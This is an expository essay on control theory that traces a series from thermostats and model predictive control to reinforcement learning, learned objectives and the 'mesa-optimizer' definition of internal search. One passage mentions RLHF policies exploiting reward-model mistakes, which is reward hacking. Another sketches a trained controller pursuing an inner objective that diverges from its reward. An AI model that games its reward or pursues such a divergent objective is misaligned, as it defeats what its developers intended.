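After adjusting for weather, the heat pump used 18.1% less energy with the planner than without it (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 19.1 °C instead of 19.9 °C. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduces the saving to 11.3% (7.3% to 15.2%), which is a fairer estimate of what better planning achieved. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the same controller in another house would take about nine days of work. That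 is a lot of labor to save around a tenth of a single home's heating energy.

### The Neurothermostat

A controller can plan ahead even if the heater it controls can only be on or off. *The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, presented such a controller for an ordinary furnace in the 1990s. Every ten minutes, the controller evaluated all 4,096 on-off sequences for the next two hours, chose the one with the lowest expected cost and carried out the first step of that sequence.

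Its model of the house was a fixed formula of the same kind as the example room's. With the published values for the house and furnace, it is approximately

next temperature = 0.97 × current temperature + 0.03 × outside temperature + 1.3u

The learned part predicted whether anyone would be home. A lookup table captured the regular daily schedule, and a small neural network learned the remaining patterns from the time, the day of the week and recent comings and goings. The cost was the price of gas plus a dollar value for discomfort, which counted only when someone was home. Discomfort was zero within 1 °C of 22.5 °C and grew with the square of the deviation beyond that range. To express it in dollars, Mozer and colleagues asked how many hours of work a person would lose by spending a day in a house 5 °C too cold, and multiplied the answer by a salary of $28 an hour.

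They compared the Neurothermostat with three thermostat policies that switched the same furnace. One held 22.5 °C all the time, one lowered the setpoint to 18 °C whenever the house was empty, and one followed a schedule based on average departure and return times. All four could only turn the furnace on or off, but only the Neurothermostat used a plant model and a search to choose between the two. A controller's place in the series therefore does not depend on its actuator. A controller that learns also does not necessarily learn its objective. In the Neurothermostat, a neural network learned to predict the occupant's movements, but people wrote the cost function.

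The results used eight months of occupancy records from a real house:

| Policy | Daily cost, discomfort weighted lightly | Daily cost, discomfort weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Lower setpoint when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Scheduled setback | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The simulated house had a constant outdoor temperature of 0 °C and followed exactly the formula that the controller used for planning. The controller could be wrong only about when people would be home, so the figures probably overstate its performance. The policies it beat were also simple. In later slides titled *The Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues ask whether a simple rule-based system would do 99% of the job. With discomfort weighted heavily, a thermostat that never changed its setpoint cost only 80 cents a day more than the controller.

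## Controllers that give the same outputs without searching

For some control problems, engineers can prove that a simple rule always gives the output a search would have found, so the rule can replace a planner. Someone who sees only the temperatures and heater settings then cannot tell whether the controller searches.

### Minimum-time control

Suppose the only goal is to bring a cold room to 20 °C as soon as possible. A planner could compare heating schedules to find the fastest, but the room's equation already shows that it is full power. More power now makes the next temperature higher, and a higher temperature now makes every later temperature higher too. Full power therefore keeps the room at least as warm at every moment as any other schedule would, so no other schedule reaches 20 °C sooner. By the same reasoning, the fastest way to cool a room that is above 20 °C is to turn the heater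 off. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 °C and off above it follows this minimum-time law.

In the 1950s Lev Pontryagin and colleagues in Moscow found a general condition for optimal control, now called the maximum principle. For a plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with running cost L, the best input at each moment minimizes

H = L + λᵀ(Ax + Bu)

Here x is the plant's state, and λ measures how much a small change in each part of the state would change the future cost. When the cost is elapsed time, L equals 1 whatever the input is, so the input appears only in λᵀBu. This term is linear in u, so it is lowest at one end of the input's range. The best input is therefore always at its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of λᵀB. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

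The same argument applies to any cost that is linear in the input, such as the price of fuel. It fails if λᵀB stays at zero for a while, because every input then gives the same H and intermediate values may be best. In minimum-time problems this cannot happen if the plant is linear and has one input that can influence every part of its state. With a quadratic cost on the input, H curves upward as the input varies, so its lowest point can lie between the limits. In a simulated distillation column from *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming* (Lamakani and Pistikopoulos, 2026), the best input from one starting state stays at its limit for about 20 seconds and then moves to intermediate values.

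The thermostat is optimal here only because the example room has a single temperature. A real radiator stays hot after the heater goes off. To settle the room at 20 °C as quickly as possible, the controller has to run the heater at full power and switch it off early, so that the heat left in the radiator warms the room the rest of the way. An ordinary thermostat would switch off too late, and the room would overshoot. But the optimal controller still follows a fixed rule. It compares the room and radiator temperatures with a switching curve that an engineer can calculate in advance.

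### Planning one step ahead

Now take a predictive controller that plans a single step and minimizes

(next temperature − 20)² + 4.5 × (u − 0.5)²

The second term penalizes departures from half power, which is the holding power when it is 5 °C outside. The room's equation gives the next temperature as 0.9T + 0.5 + 3u. Subtracting 20 and rearranging, the predicted miss is

3(u − 0.5) − 0.9(20 − T)

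The cost is a bowl in u, so its minimum is where the slope is zero:

6 × [3(u − 0.5) − 0.9(20 − T)] + 9(u − 0.5) = 0

27(u − 0.5) = 5.4(20 − T)

u = 0.5 + 0.2 × (20 − T)

If this value is above 1 or below 0, the best available power is the nearer limit. The planner uses full power below 17.5 °C, turns the heater off above 22.5 °C, and follows the straight line in between. The earlier proportional controller follows the same rule when its gain is 0.2 and its reset is fixed at 0.5.

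At 19 °C, a program that searched by trial would find a lower penalty at a power of 0.7 (0.27) than at 0.6 or 0.8 (both 0.405). The proportional controller also outputs 0.7, by multiplying the 1 °C error by 0.2 and adding 0.5.

Replacing the 4.5 with another weight w changes the gain to 2.7/(9 + w), so every gain up to 0.3 is optimal for some weight.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

A longer horizon does not necessarily require a more complicated law. Let x be the room's deviation from 20 °C and v the heater's deviation from half power, so the room obeys

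next x = 0.9x + 3v

The controller should now minimize the sum of x² + 4.5v² over all future steps. Ignore the heater's limits for the moment, and suppose the lowest possible cost starting from a deviation x is Px², for some number P. The best v then minimizes 4.5v² + P(0.9x + 3v)², which gives

v = −[2.7P/(4.5 + 9P)] × x

The number in square brackets is the gain. Setting P to 1 counts only the next temperature and gives the one-step gain of 0.2. To look one step further ahead, the engineer substitutes the best v back into the cost and gets a new P:

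new P = 1 + 3.645P/(4.5 + 9P)

Repeating this gives gains of 0.2, 0.2153, 0.2162 and 0.2163 for horizons of one to four steps. After that the gain hardly changes, so optimizing over the whole future gives a proportional law with a gain of 0.216.

Engineers call this controller the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). For a plant with many state variables, P and the gain become matrices, and the formula that updates P becomes the Riccati equation. The engineer solves it once, and the installed controller only multiplies the measured or estimated state by fixed gains.

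You also can't tell from the outputs how far ahead a controller looks. If the weight on v² were 6.16 instead of 4.5, the infinite-horizon controller would have a gain of 0.2, the same as the one-step planner with a weight of 4.5.

The derivation assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost and no limits on the input. Real heaters have limits, and clipping the LQR law's output to the range 0 to 1 is not always optimal when the plant has more than one state variable. With the radiator, for example, a controller may need to reduce the heat early because it cannot actively cool the radiator later.

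### Explicit MPC

When the heater's settings have limits, the optimal law is several formulas instead of one, each for a different range of starting temperatures. The planner that had half an hour to warm a room from 17 °C found the settings 0.18, 1 and 1. An engineer can solve the same problem for every starting temperature T at once. If the last two settings are again at full power, the best first setting is 5.28 − 0.3T, which is between 0 and 1 only if the room starts between 14.3 and 17.6 °C. In a colder room the first setting should also be 1, and in a warmer room it should be 0.

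| Room temperature half an hour before people arrive | First heater setting |
|---|---|
| Below 14.3 °C | 1 |
| 14.3 to 17.6 °C | 5.28 − 0.3T |
| Above 17.6 °C | 0 |

At 17 °C the table gives 0.18, as the solver did. Two similar tables cover the readings with twenty and ten minutes left, and the three tables together replace the planner.

This works for any MPC with a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) describes an algorithm for computing the control law and shows that the law is continuous and piecewise linear. Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari, Vivek Dua and Efstratios Pistikopoulos published the full result in 2002. The law is "piecewise affine", meaning that the possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the input is a fixed linear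 function of the state plus a constant. In this method, which engineers call explicit MPC, the controller looks up the region that contains the current state and evaluates that region's formula.

Each region corresponds to one combination of limits that the optimal plan reaches. Checking every combination soon takes too long as the problem grows. In lecture slides titled *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Kvasnica count more than a million combinations for a plant with two state variables, two inputs and a horizon of five steps. Faster algorithms start in one region, cross each of its boundaries to find its neighbors, and continue until no new regions appear.

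The number of regions can still grow exponentially with the horizon, which *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) identifies as the method's main challenge. Jones and Kvasnica recommend explicit MPC only for plants with about three to six state variables and tables of about 1,000 regions. The number of regions is also hard to predict. One of their examples has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending on the value of a single weight in the cost function.

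Some of these regions are redundant. The room's full three-step plan has seven regions, but in five of them the first step has the heater off, so the table above needs only three rows. *A Neural Approximation to the Explicit Solution of Constrained Linear MPC* gives an example in which 201 regions share 93 formulas. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos reduced the number of regions by treating time as continuous. Their controller for a distillation column had 23 regions with a ten-step horizon and five in continuous time, although the formulas in those five are more complicated.

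### Neural networks that copy MPC

A neural network can store the same law in another form. A common type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Two of these reproduce the one-step planner for the room exactly:

u = max(0, 0.2 × (22.5 − T)) − max(0, 0.2 × (17.5 − T))

At 20 °C this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and at 15 °C it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) proves that ReLU networks can exactly represent every linear-quadratic explicit MPC law, also by writing each law as a difference between two simpler functions.

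In practice, engineers usually train a smaller network to approximate the law. They solve the MPC problem for thousands of states and adjust the network until its outputs match the solutions. Karg and Lucia did this for two masses connected by springs. The exact table had 2,317 regions and took up 691.9 kB, while a network with six layers of six neurons, trained on about 26,000 solutions, took up 1.93 kB. In 10,000 simulations, the network took 1.5% longer on average than the table to bring the masses to rest. It kept the plant within its limits from 97.7% as many starting points as the table did.

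Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, aimed to guarantee that such errors do no harm. They designed an MPC that could tolerate errors of up to 0.05 in its input, a tenth of the allowed range. They trained a network on 6.4 million solutions for a simulated chemical reactor, spaced so that every state was within 0.006 of a training example. The network's error at the examples was under 0.01. Between examples, the MPC's output could change by at most about 3.15 per unit of distance and the network's by 3.5. This adds an error of at most about 0.006 × (3.15 + 3.5) = 0.04, which keeps the total within 0.05.

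In 16,000 test evaluations, the largest error was below 0.001, and neither controller broke a limit. The guarantee's weak point is the figure of 3.15, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from 10,000 sample states rather than proved. The method also scales badly because the number of examples needed to cover the states grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The network that copies the MPC contains no solver and doesn't compare plans, even though a search produced every example it learned from. A definition of "mesa-optimizer" that requires internal search would therefore exclude the network but include the MPC whose outputs it reproduces. A network trained by reinforcement learning may have no known MPC to compare it with.

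### Memory and computing time

Tables and networks can be much faster than solvers. For a controller that limits the temperature of a multi-core computer chip, Jones and Kvasnica report that an explicit law needed about 10,700 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 4.12 million for a commercial solver. The law took 196 seconds to compute beforehand and 71 kB to store. Another explicit law, for a building controller that used weather forecasts, had only 30 regions, few enough to run in a light switch.

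On Alsmeier and colleagues' reactor, the MPC took an average of 20.7 milliseconds per decision, and the network took 0.59. This difference can determine whether a controller is usable. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that exact MPC consistently missed the tool's one-millisecond deadline, while a network copy met it.

Timing can also provide evidence of search when the outputs do not. The reactor's MPC took between 16 and 86 milliseconds, and its time varied because some states need more solver iterations than others. The network never took more than 2 milliseconds. But an engineer could hide this difference by delaying every output until a fixed deadline.

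### Changing the cost, the limits or the model

The planner and the stored table differ more when the problem changes. In the earlier example, the room is at 17 °C half an hour before people arrive. If we change one thing at a time, the planner receives each change and solves the problem again, while the table stays the same.

| Change | Planner's first setting | Table's first setting |
|---|---|---|
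| None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Heat costs ten times as much | 0 | 0.18 |
| Target is 22 °C instead of 20 °C | 1 | 0.18 |
| Outside temperature is −5 °C | 1 | 0.18 |
| Heater can supply only 60% power | 0.6 | 0.18 |

In the last case, 0.18 is still a permitted setting but no longer a good one. The planner starts heating at 60% immediately because it can't catch up later, and the room reaches 18.6 °C. The table delays heating as if full power will be available, so the room is at only 17.6 °C when people arrive.

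The planner has an advantage only if a person, a sensor or an estimator like the one in a self-tuning regulator updates its model or limits. If the heater weakened without such an update, the planner would solve the old problem again and also output 0.18. To test whether a controller searches, it is therefore better to change the cost function or model it uses and check whether its outputs become optimal for the new problem than to watch how it responds to a colder day.

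A table can pass this test too, if its designers indexed it by whatever changes. Adding the outside temperature to the room's table turns the middle formula into

u = 5.84 − 0.3T − 0.112 × (outside temperature)

With the result cut off at 0 and 1, this gives the correct setting of 1 when it is −5 °C outside, but it still gives the wrong setting when the price of heat changes. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), which applies the method to type 1 diabetes, describes the same remedy for networks. If designers include the changing parameters of the model, cost or limits as inputs during training, the network can respond to them without retraining. However, according to *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), adding model parameters as inputs causes a combinatorial explosion in the number of training examples needed.

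Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, tested a cheaper alternative on real hardware. The task was to swing a pendulum upright by moving the cart it hung from, and then balance it. They trained one network to copy an MPC designed for a nominal machine, and a second to predict how the MPC's output would change with small changes in mass, friction and motor strength. The controller adds this correction:

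u = copied output + sensitivity × (actual parameters − nominal parameters)

Hose and colleagues tested the correction on two machines that both differed from the nominal one. The copy without the correction failed on both. The corrected version, using the same networks, succeeded on both when given each machine's measured parameters, but failed on the second machine when given the first machine's parameters. The correction is a linear approximation, so it works only for moderate changes, and only in parameters chosen beforehand. Computing the 368,000 training solutions took more than 12,000 processor-core hours, so generating a new set for every machine would have been impractical.

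Other methods also reduce the need to recompute tables or retrain networks. *Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) stores two tables, computed for two settings of the cost function, and blends their outputs to approximate the output for settings in between. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments on the machine to choose the parameters for a neural network that copies the controller. Without such additions, engineers who want to change the model or the cost function have to generate new data and retrain the network, as *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) points out.

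Responding correctly to one new goal is therefore weak evidence of search, because the designers may have anticipated that goal. Responding correctly to many new combinations of goals is stronger evidence, because storing all the answers takes much more memory. A plain grid with 100 values each for room temperature, outside temperature, target, price, heater strength and heater limit would have a trillion entries. The planner needs only those six numbers and a short program. If a small device handles all the combinations, it is probably computing its answers instead of looking them up, but it could still be using a formula, as LQR does.

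## Reinforcement learning and learned objectives

The stored control laws described so far all came from a plant model. Someone solved the planning problem with the room's equation and saved the answers. A reinforcement-learning program can learn such a law without the equation, by trying heater settings and recording how well each one works.

### Reward, policy and value function

An engineer starts by writing a reward, a number that the program receives after every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the idea with a thermostat that receives 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70 °F and 0 otherwise. For the example room, the reward is 1 if the next temperature is within 1.5 °C of 20 °C and 0 otherwise.

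The program looks for a policy that maximizes the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A value function estimates this sum. V(x) is the expected total from state x onward, and Q(x, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible from then on. A program with accurate Q values can choose well by picking the action with the highest Q value.

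V serves the same purpose as the terminal cost in MPC, with the sign reversed. If the terminal cost was exact, the planner had to look only one step ahead, but it still needed the room's equation to predict the temperature after each action. Q already accounts for the effect of each action, so the program can choose one without predicting a temperature.

### Q-learning in the room

Christopher Watkins introduced a method for learning these values, called Q-learning, in a 1989 thesis. After each step, the program changes one entry in a table:

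Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, x′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the actual reward with the best estimate for the new state. The step size α sets how far the entry moves toward the newer estimate.

Give the room's table one row for each degree of temperature and two columns, "on" and "off". All entries start at 0, and α is 0.5. The room is at 19.2 °C and the program happens to choose "on". The temperature rises to 20.8 °C, which earns a reward of 1. The entries for 20 to 21 °C are still 0, so

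Q(19 to 20 °C, on) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

The program then chooses "off". The room returns to 19.2 °C and earns another 1. The best entry for that temperature is now 0.5, so

Q(20 to 21 °C, off) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.725

The second entry is larger because it also counts some of the reward that should follow. In this way, information about later rewards spreads back to earlier actions. This is necessary in a room at 16 °C, for example, because "on" and "off" both earn 0 at first. Ten minutes of heat bring the room to 17.9 °C, where it can earn its first reward in one more step, while ten minutes without heat bring it to 14.9 °C, where it needs two. The correct Q values are 9 for "on" and 8.1 for "off".

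The program sometimes picks an action at random, because if it always picked the action with the highest entry, it might never test the others. After enough trials, the entries for 19 to 20 °C approach 10 for "on" and 9 for "off", and those for 20 to 21 °C approach 9 for "on" and 10 for "off". A wrong choice loses only one step's reward, because the program can bring the room back into range on the next step.

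### Training that produces a thermostat

The best action is "on" in every row below 20 °C and "off" in every row above it, so the learned policy is the on-off rule of an ordinary thermostat. Lambert also arrives at a rule that turns the heater on below 70 °F, and notes that it may not be the best rule for every room.

For the example room, the best rule is to turn the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. At exactly 20 °C, ten minutes of heat bring the room to 21.5 °C and ten minutes without heat bring it to 18.5 °C, the two ends of the rewarded range. From any lower temperature in the range, turning the heater off would let the room get too cold, and from any higher one, turning it on would make the room too warm. An engineer could replace the table with a bimetallic strip, so the most elaborate design process in the series can produce the simplest controller.

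The switching temperature can differ from the target, however. When it is −5 °C outside, a thermostat set to 20 °C lets the room fall to 17.7 °C. In that weather, the rule that earns the most reward switches at 21.1 °C, which keeps the room between 18.5 and 21.5 °C. A program trained only on such days, with a fine enough table, would produce a thermostat set to 21.1 °C. Its reward is centered on 20 °C, so anyone who took the stored number for the objective would be off by about a degree.

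Learned policies for more complicated machines can also be simple. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports that learned controllers restricted to the extreme settings of each motor solved many standard continuous-control benchmarks almost as well as possible. This agrees with Pontryagin's principle, since many of these benchmarks don't penalize the action. The paper also warns that switching between extremes can damage real machines.

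Some engineers use reinforcement learning to design a simple controller. *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* (Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to balance a simulated pole on a cart, then converts it into PID gains, which are easier to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) tunes the PID gains directly by random search, without an intermediate policy.

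### Direct adaptive optimal control

A program that revises its control law in response to experience resembles an adaptive controller. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) makes this connection, starting by dividing control problems into two classes. In tracking problems, the plant should follow a known reference, such as a setpoint or a planned path. In optimal control problems, the plant should maximize or minimize an overall score, and the path that does this may not be known in advance. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to walk on two legs may be unable to specify how each limb should move, but can ask for forward motion without falling or damage.

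Adaptive control already had well-known methods for tracking, including reference models and self-tuning regulators. The few adaptive methods for optimal control were almost all indirect, meaning they estimated a model of the plant and recomputed the control law from it. This calculation takes little computation for a linear tracking problem but can take an enormous amount for a nonlinear optimal control problem, and the controller has to repeat it whenever the estimates change. Q-learning avoids it by estimating the value of each action directly.

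Reinforcement learning therefore differs from the MIT rule in two ways. First, it learns from a score instead of a reference. An error of −0.5 °C gives the direction in which the output should move, but a reward of 0 does not indicate which action would have been better. Second, it accounts for delayed consequences through the γ term. Neither feature was entirely new to control theory, since Feldbaum's exact dual controller also minimized a cost over many steps. But that controller needed an impossibly large calculation, whereas a Q-learning update takes a few arithmetic operations.

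Both fields also require the controller to vary its actions in order to learn. An adaptive controller needs commands that vary enough to reveal the plant's parameters. Watkins proved that the Q table converges to the correct values if the step sizes shrink suitably and the program keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition, because any method that could solve the problem would have to meet it. Trying every action is a stronger demand in an occupied house, where it means sometimes turning the heater off on a freezing night.

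A table also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A neural network can replace it and estimate Q for states the program has not visited, but in 1991 nobody knew how far the convergence guarantee extended to such approximations.

### Learning with and without a plant model

Q-learning is model-free. Its table fails the test for an explicit plant model because nobody can calculate the next temperature from an entry of 9. The table also has no number for heater strength that the household could correct after installing a stronger heater. If the household wants the room at 18 °C instead, the program has to learn new entries.

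At each step, the program compares the table's stored scores for "on" and "off" and picks the action with the higher score, without looking ahead. Once an engineer replaces the table with the thermostat rule, the program no longer makes even this comparison.

Other model-free methods adjust the policy itself. A policy-gradient method tries slightly varied actions and changes the policy's parameters to make the more successful actions more likely. An actor-critic method trains two networks, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates their value, but the finished controller needs only the actor.

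"Model-free" describes the learning method, and a model may still be used elsewhere. Reiter and colleagues point out that many successful model-free projects train in a simulator. The simulator can be far more complicated than any model MPC could use, because the controller doesn't need it once training ends.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the program has its own model of the plant, which it usually learns. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested an early example, Dyna, on a small maze. After each real move, the program updated its model of the maze. It then used the model to simulate moves and learned from them as it did from real ones.

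Without imaginary moves, the program learned only the last step of the route from its first trip to the goal, and about one more step from each later trip. With 100 imaginary moves for every real one, it had usually found the shortest route by the fourth trip. When Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps, the versions based on Q-learning found a longer one. When he opened a shortcut instead, only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found it. That version earned slightly less reward while the paths stayed the same.

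Dyna plans by simulating individual moves, whereas MPC lays out whole sequences of actions and scores them. Each simulated move changes one estimate, and after many moves these changes produce a good route. A controller can therefore plan with a plant model without searching over action sequences.

Other model-based programs do search over sequences of actions. After their month of MPC in the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues ran Ibex-RL, a reinforcement-learning controller, there for another month. It learned a model of the house, first from past data and then during operation, and planned with it much as MPC does. They call the boundary between MPC and model-based reinforcement learning "blurry" because many MPC systems also learn their models from data and some keep updating them.

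After adjustment for weather, Ibex-RL used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, and MPC used 18.1% less. The 95% confidence interval for Ibex-RL runs from 2.6% to 38.3%, which is far wider than the difference between the two. Ibex-RL also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Its clearer advantage was in labor, since setting it up in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for MPC.

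A program can generally learn from less data if it uses a plant model. Matni and colleagues cite a proof that, for some linear plants with quadratic costs, common model-free methods need at least n times as much data as a simple model-based one, where n is the number of state variables.

### Comparison with MPC

Reinforcement learning usually comes last in the series, but it is a way of producing a control law, and the resulting controllers vary in complexity. The learned thermostat is internally simpler than any MPC controller, while Ibex-RL has a learned model and a planner.

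Reiter and colleagues treat MPC and reinforcement learning as two ways to approximately solve the same problem. MPC does most of its computing while it runs, whereas reinforcement learning does most of it beforehand. A learned policy therefore responds quickly but copes poorly with a changed plant or limit, like the tables and networks that replace MPC. MPC has better methods for respecting limits and stronger stability theory, but a learned policy can work directly from camera images or other raw sensor data, which are hard to fit into an optimization problem.

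In the practical comparisons reviewed, most researchers who had a good plant model found that MPC performed better than reinforcement learning. The advantage was under 4% in two studies and 16% in a third. Reinforcement learning tended to do better when the model was poor, and it also beat MPC in races between real drones.

Comparisons between MPC and reinforcement learning are hard to interpret if the two controllers have different objectives. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) gave MPC and two model-free learners the same cost function in a simulated house with a heat pump. With the heaviest weight on comfort, the three controllers' energy use differed by at most 2%. Replacing the weighted cost with a strict comfort requirement changed energy use by 7% to 33%. In this house, the choice of objective affected energy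 use more than the choice between planning and learning.

The controllers needed very different amounts of data. The engineers fitted the MPC's model to two weeks of operating data. Each learner trained on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years of heating, so it could only have trained in a simulator. MPC also had the benefit of perfect forecasts.

### Four meanings of "learned objective"

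The third question about the series was which controller is the first to learn its objective instead of receiving it from a person. "Learned objective" can refer to at least four things, so reinforcement learning is a less obvious answer than it seems.

The first is the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. An engineer decides what the program is rewarded for, and the program learns how to get that reward. In the example room, someone chose 20 °C and the margin of 1.5 °C. Engineers often have to experiment with these choices. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies, which found 68 reward structures whose weights the researchers had set by trial and error.

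The second is the value function, which forecasts how much of the given reward will follow. It can look like an objective because it is learned and the program uses it to rank actions, but the reward is still the standard for whether its forecasts are right. If the table has an entry of 10 for an action that actually leads to a total of 9, further training lowers the entry.

Some programs also learn a weight within their objective. In the learners that Liebeskind and colleagues trained under the strict comfort requirement, the weight on discomfort rose as long as the learners predicted violations of the comfort limits, much like an integral term. People had set those limits, so the learners learned only how heavily to penalize violations in order to meet them.

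The third meaning is a learned reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior, such as a year of manual thermostat settings, and infers a reward that would explain it. Usually more than one reward would fit. Two of the earlier planners had different horizons and costs, but a gain of 0.2 was optimal for both, so the heater settings alone would not reveal which cost produced them.

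A reward model instead learns from people's judgments. Suppose a household repeatedly compares two evenings and says which was more comfortable. The usual formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each evening a score r and sets

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the household prefers 19 °C evenings to 21 °C evenings in 73% of comparisons, the score for 19 °C has to be 1 higher than the score for 21 °C. A program can fit a network to many such comparisons and then use the network's scores as the reward for training a heating policy, without anyone having to specify a target temperature.

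Chatbot developers use the same method because no one can write a formula for a good answer. As Lambert explains, ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, but here the reward comes from another trained model that approximates what people want. A policy trained against this reward model for too long can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so developers usually penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

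The fourth meaning is an objective that arises inside the trained system. Suppose training on the room's reward produced a network that compared possible heater settings and chose the one it predicted would keep the radiator at 45 °C. Nobody gave it that objective. Training would have kept it because a radiator at that temperature also kept the room near 20 °C under the training conditions. On a colder day, the same radiator temperature could leave the room below 20 °C. People who worry about mesa-optimizers have this kind of objective in mind.

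Only the third and fourth are learned objectives in the strict sense, because training determines which outcomes count as better. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore does not automatically produce a learned objective. The household thermostat that learns a temperature schedule from a motion detector fits the definition better than a Q-learning program with a fixed reward.

### A planner with an altered cost function

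Engineers sometimes deliberately give a controller an inner objective that differs from the task's objective. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, show that an MPC with a wrong plant model can still choose the best actions if its cost function differs from the task's in a way that compensates for the model's errors.

Take the earlier planner that looks one step ahead, where x is the room's deviation from 20 °C, v is the heater's deviation from half power, and the best action is v = −0.2x. Now suppose the planner's model has a heater strength of 2 instead of the true 3. With a weight of w on v², it chooses

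v = −[1.8/(4 + w)] × x

The household's own weight of 4.5 gives −0.212x, a slight overreaction. A weight of 5 gives exactly −0.2x, which is best for the household in the real room, even though the planner's model is wrong and its cost function matches nobody's preferences.

Gros and Zanon give a general recipe. Let Q* and V* be the lowest achievable future costs in the real plant. For each state s and action a, the planner should use the stage cost

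Q*(s, a) − γ × V*(next state according to the model)

and V* as its terminal cost. (If the model's prediction is random, the planner uses the average of V*.) When the planner looks one step ahead, it adds γV* of the predicted state, which cancels the second term and leaves Q*. It therefore ranks actions by their true long-run cost, however bad the prediction is. With a longer horizon, each further step adds Q* − V*, which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one, so the first action stays the same. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the result also covers MPC that plans for uncertainty and MPC with on-off inputs.

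The result requires V* to stay finite along the paths that the model predicts. A planner with an infinite horizon and no terminal cost must also meet a further condition. Gros and Zanon give an example in which the best action is −0.5 times the state. In the wrong model, this action would make the state grow by 50% at every step. The standard infinite-horizon solution is then −1.33 times the state, even with the altered cost.

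The recipe is also circular in practice, because anyone who already had Q* could use it to choose actions without a planner. Gros and Zanon therefore adjust the planner by Q-learning, with the planner's total cost for an action replacing the table entry. After each step, the program compares this total with the actual cost of the step plus the planner's new estimate of the remaining cost, then changes the numbers in the planner's cost, limits and model to shrink the difference. An exact match is impossible for most real plants, since the ideal cost can be too complicated for any formula the engineers would choose.

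Two simulations tested the method. In the first, random disturbances kept pushing the plant past a limit. The program learned to avoid most of these violations, but its plant model did not move toward the true one. When it could change only the cost and limits, it improved mainly by tightening the limits, and did less well. The second simulation was of an industrial evaporator whose product had to reach a minimum concentration. The tuned planner kept the concentration further above the minimum than a conventionally tuned one did, and its costs were about 7% lower.

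Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to a harder system, a simulated humanoid robot. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, they adjusted the robot's planner until its predicted costs matched those in recorded walks. The robot then walked better and handled disturbances better than it did with hand-tuned costs.

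In a planner like this, the cost function alone does not show what the controller is for. Someone who read the weight of 5 in the room's planner would conclude that the household dislikes changes in heater power more than it does. If the model were corrected to the true heater strength of 3 but the weight stayed at 5, the planner would choose −0.193x, which is slightly wrong again. An engineer can sort this out because the program labels which numbers are the model and which are the cost, but a trained network has no such labels.

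## Internal search as the definition of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Suppose a trained network keeps a radiator at 45 °C. Under this definition, the network is an optimizer if it compares heater settings by how close each would bring the radiator to 45 °C, but not if it follows a learned rule that turns readings into settings.

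### Bottle caps and mesa-optimizers

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm that searches for ways to do so. A designer did that search earlier by comparing possible tools for the job. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which comes from whoever or whatever designed it, from its goal, which is what the system itself searches for, so a bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. Observing a system's behavior is not enough to tell whether it is an optimizer, because that depends on the algorithm it runs.

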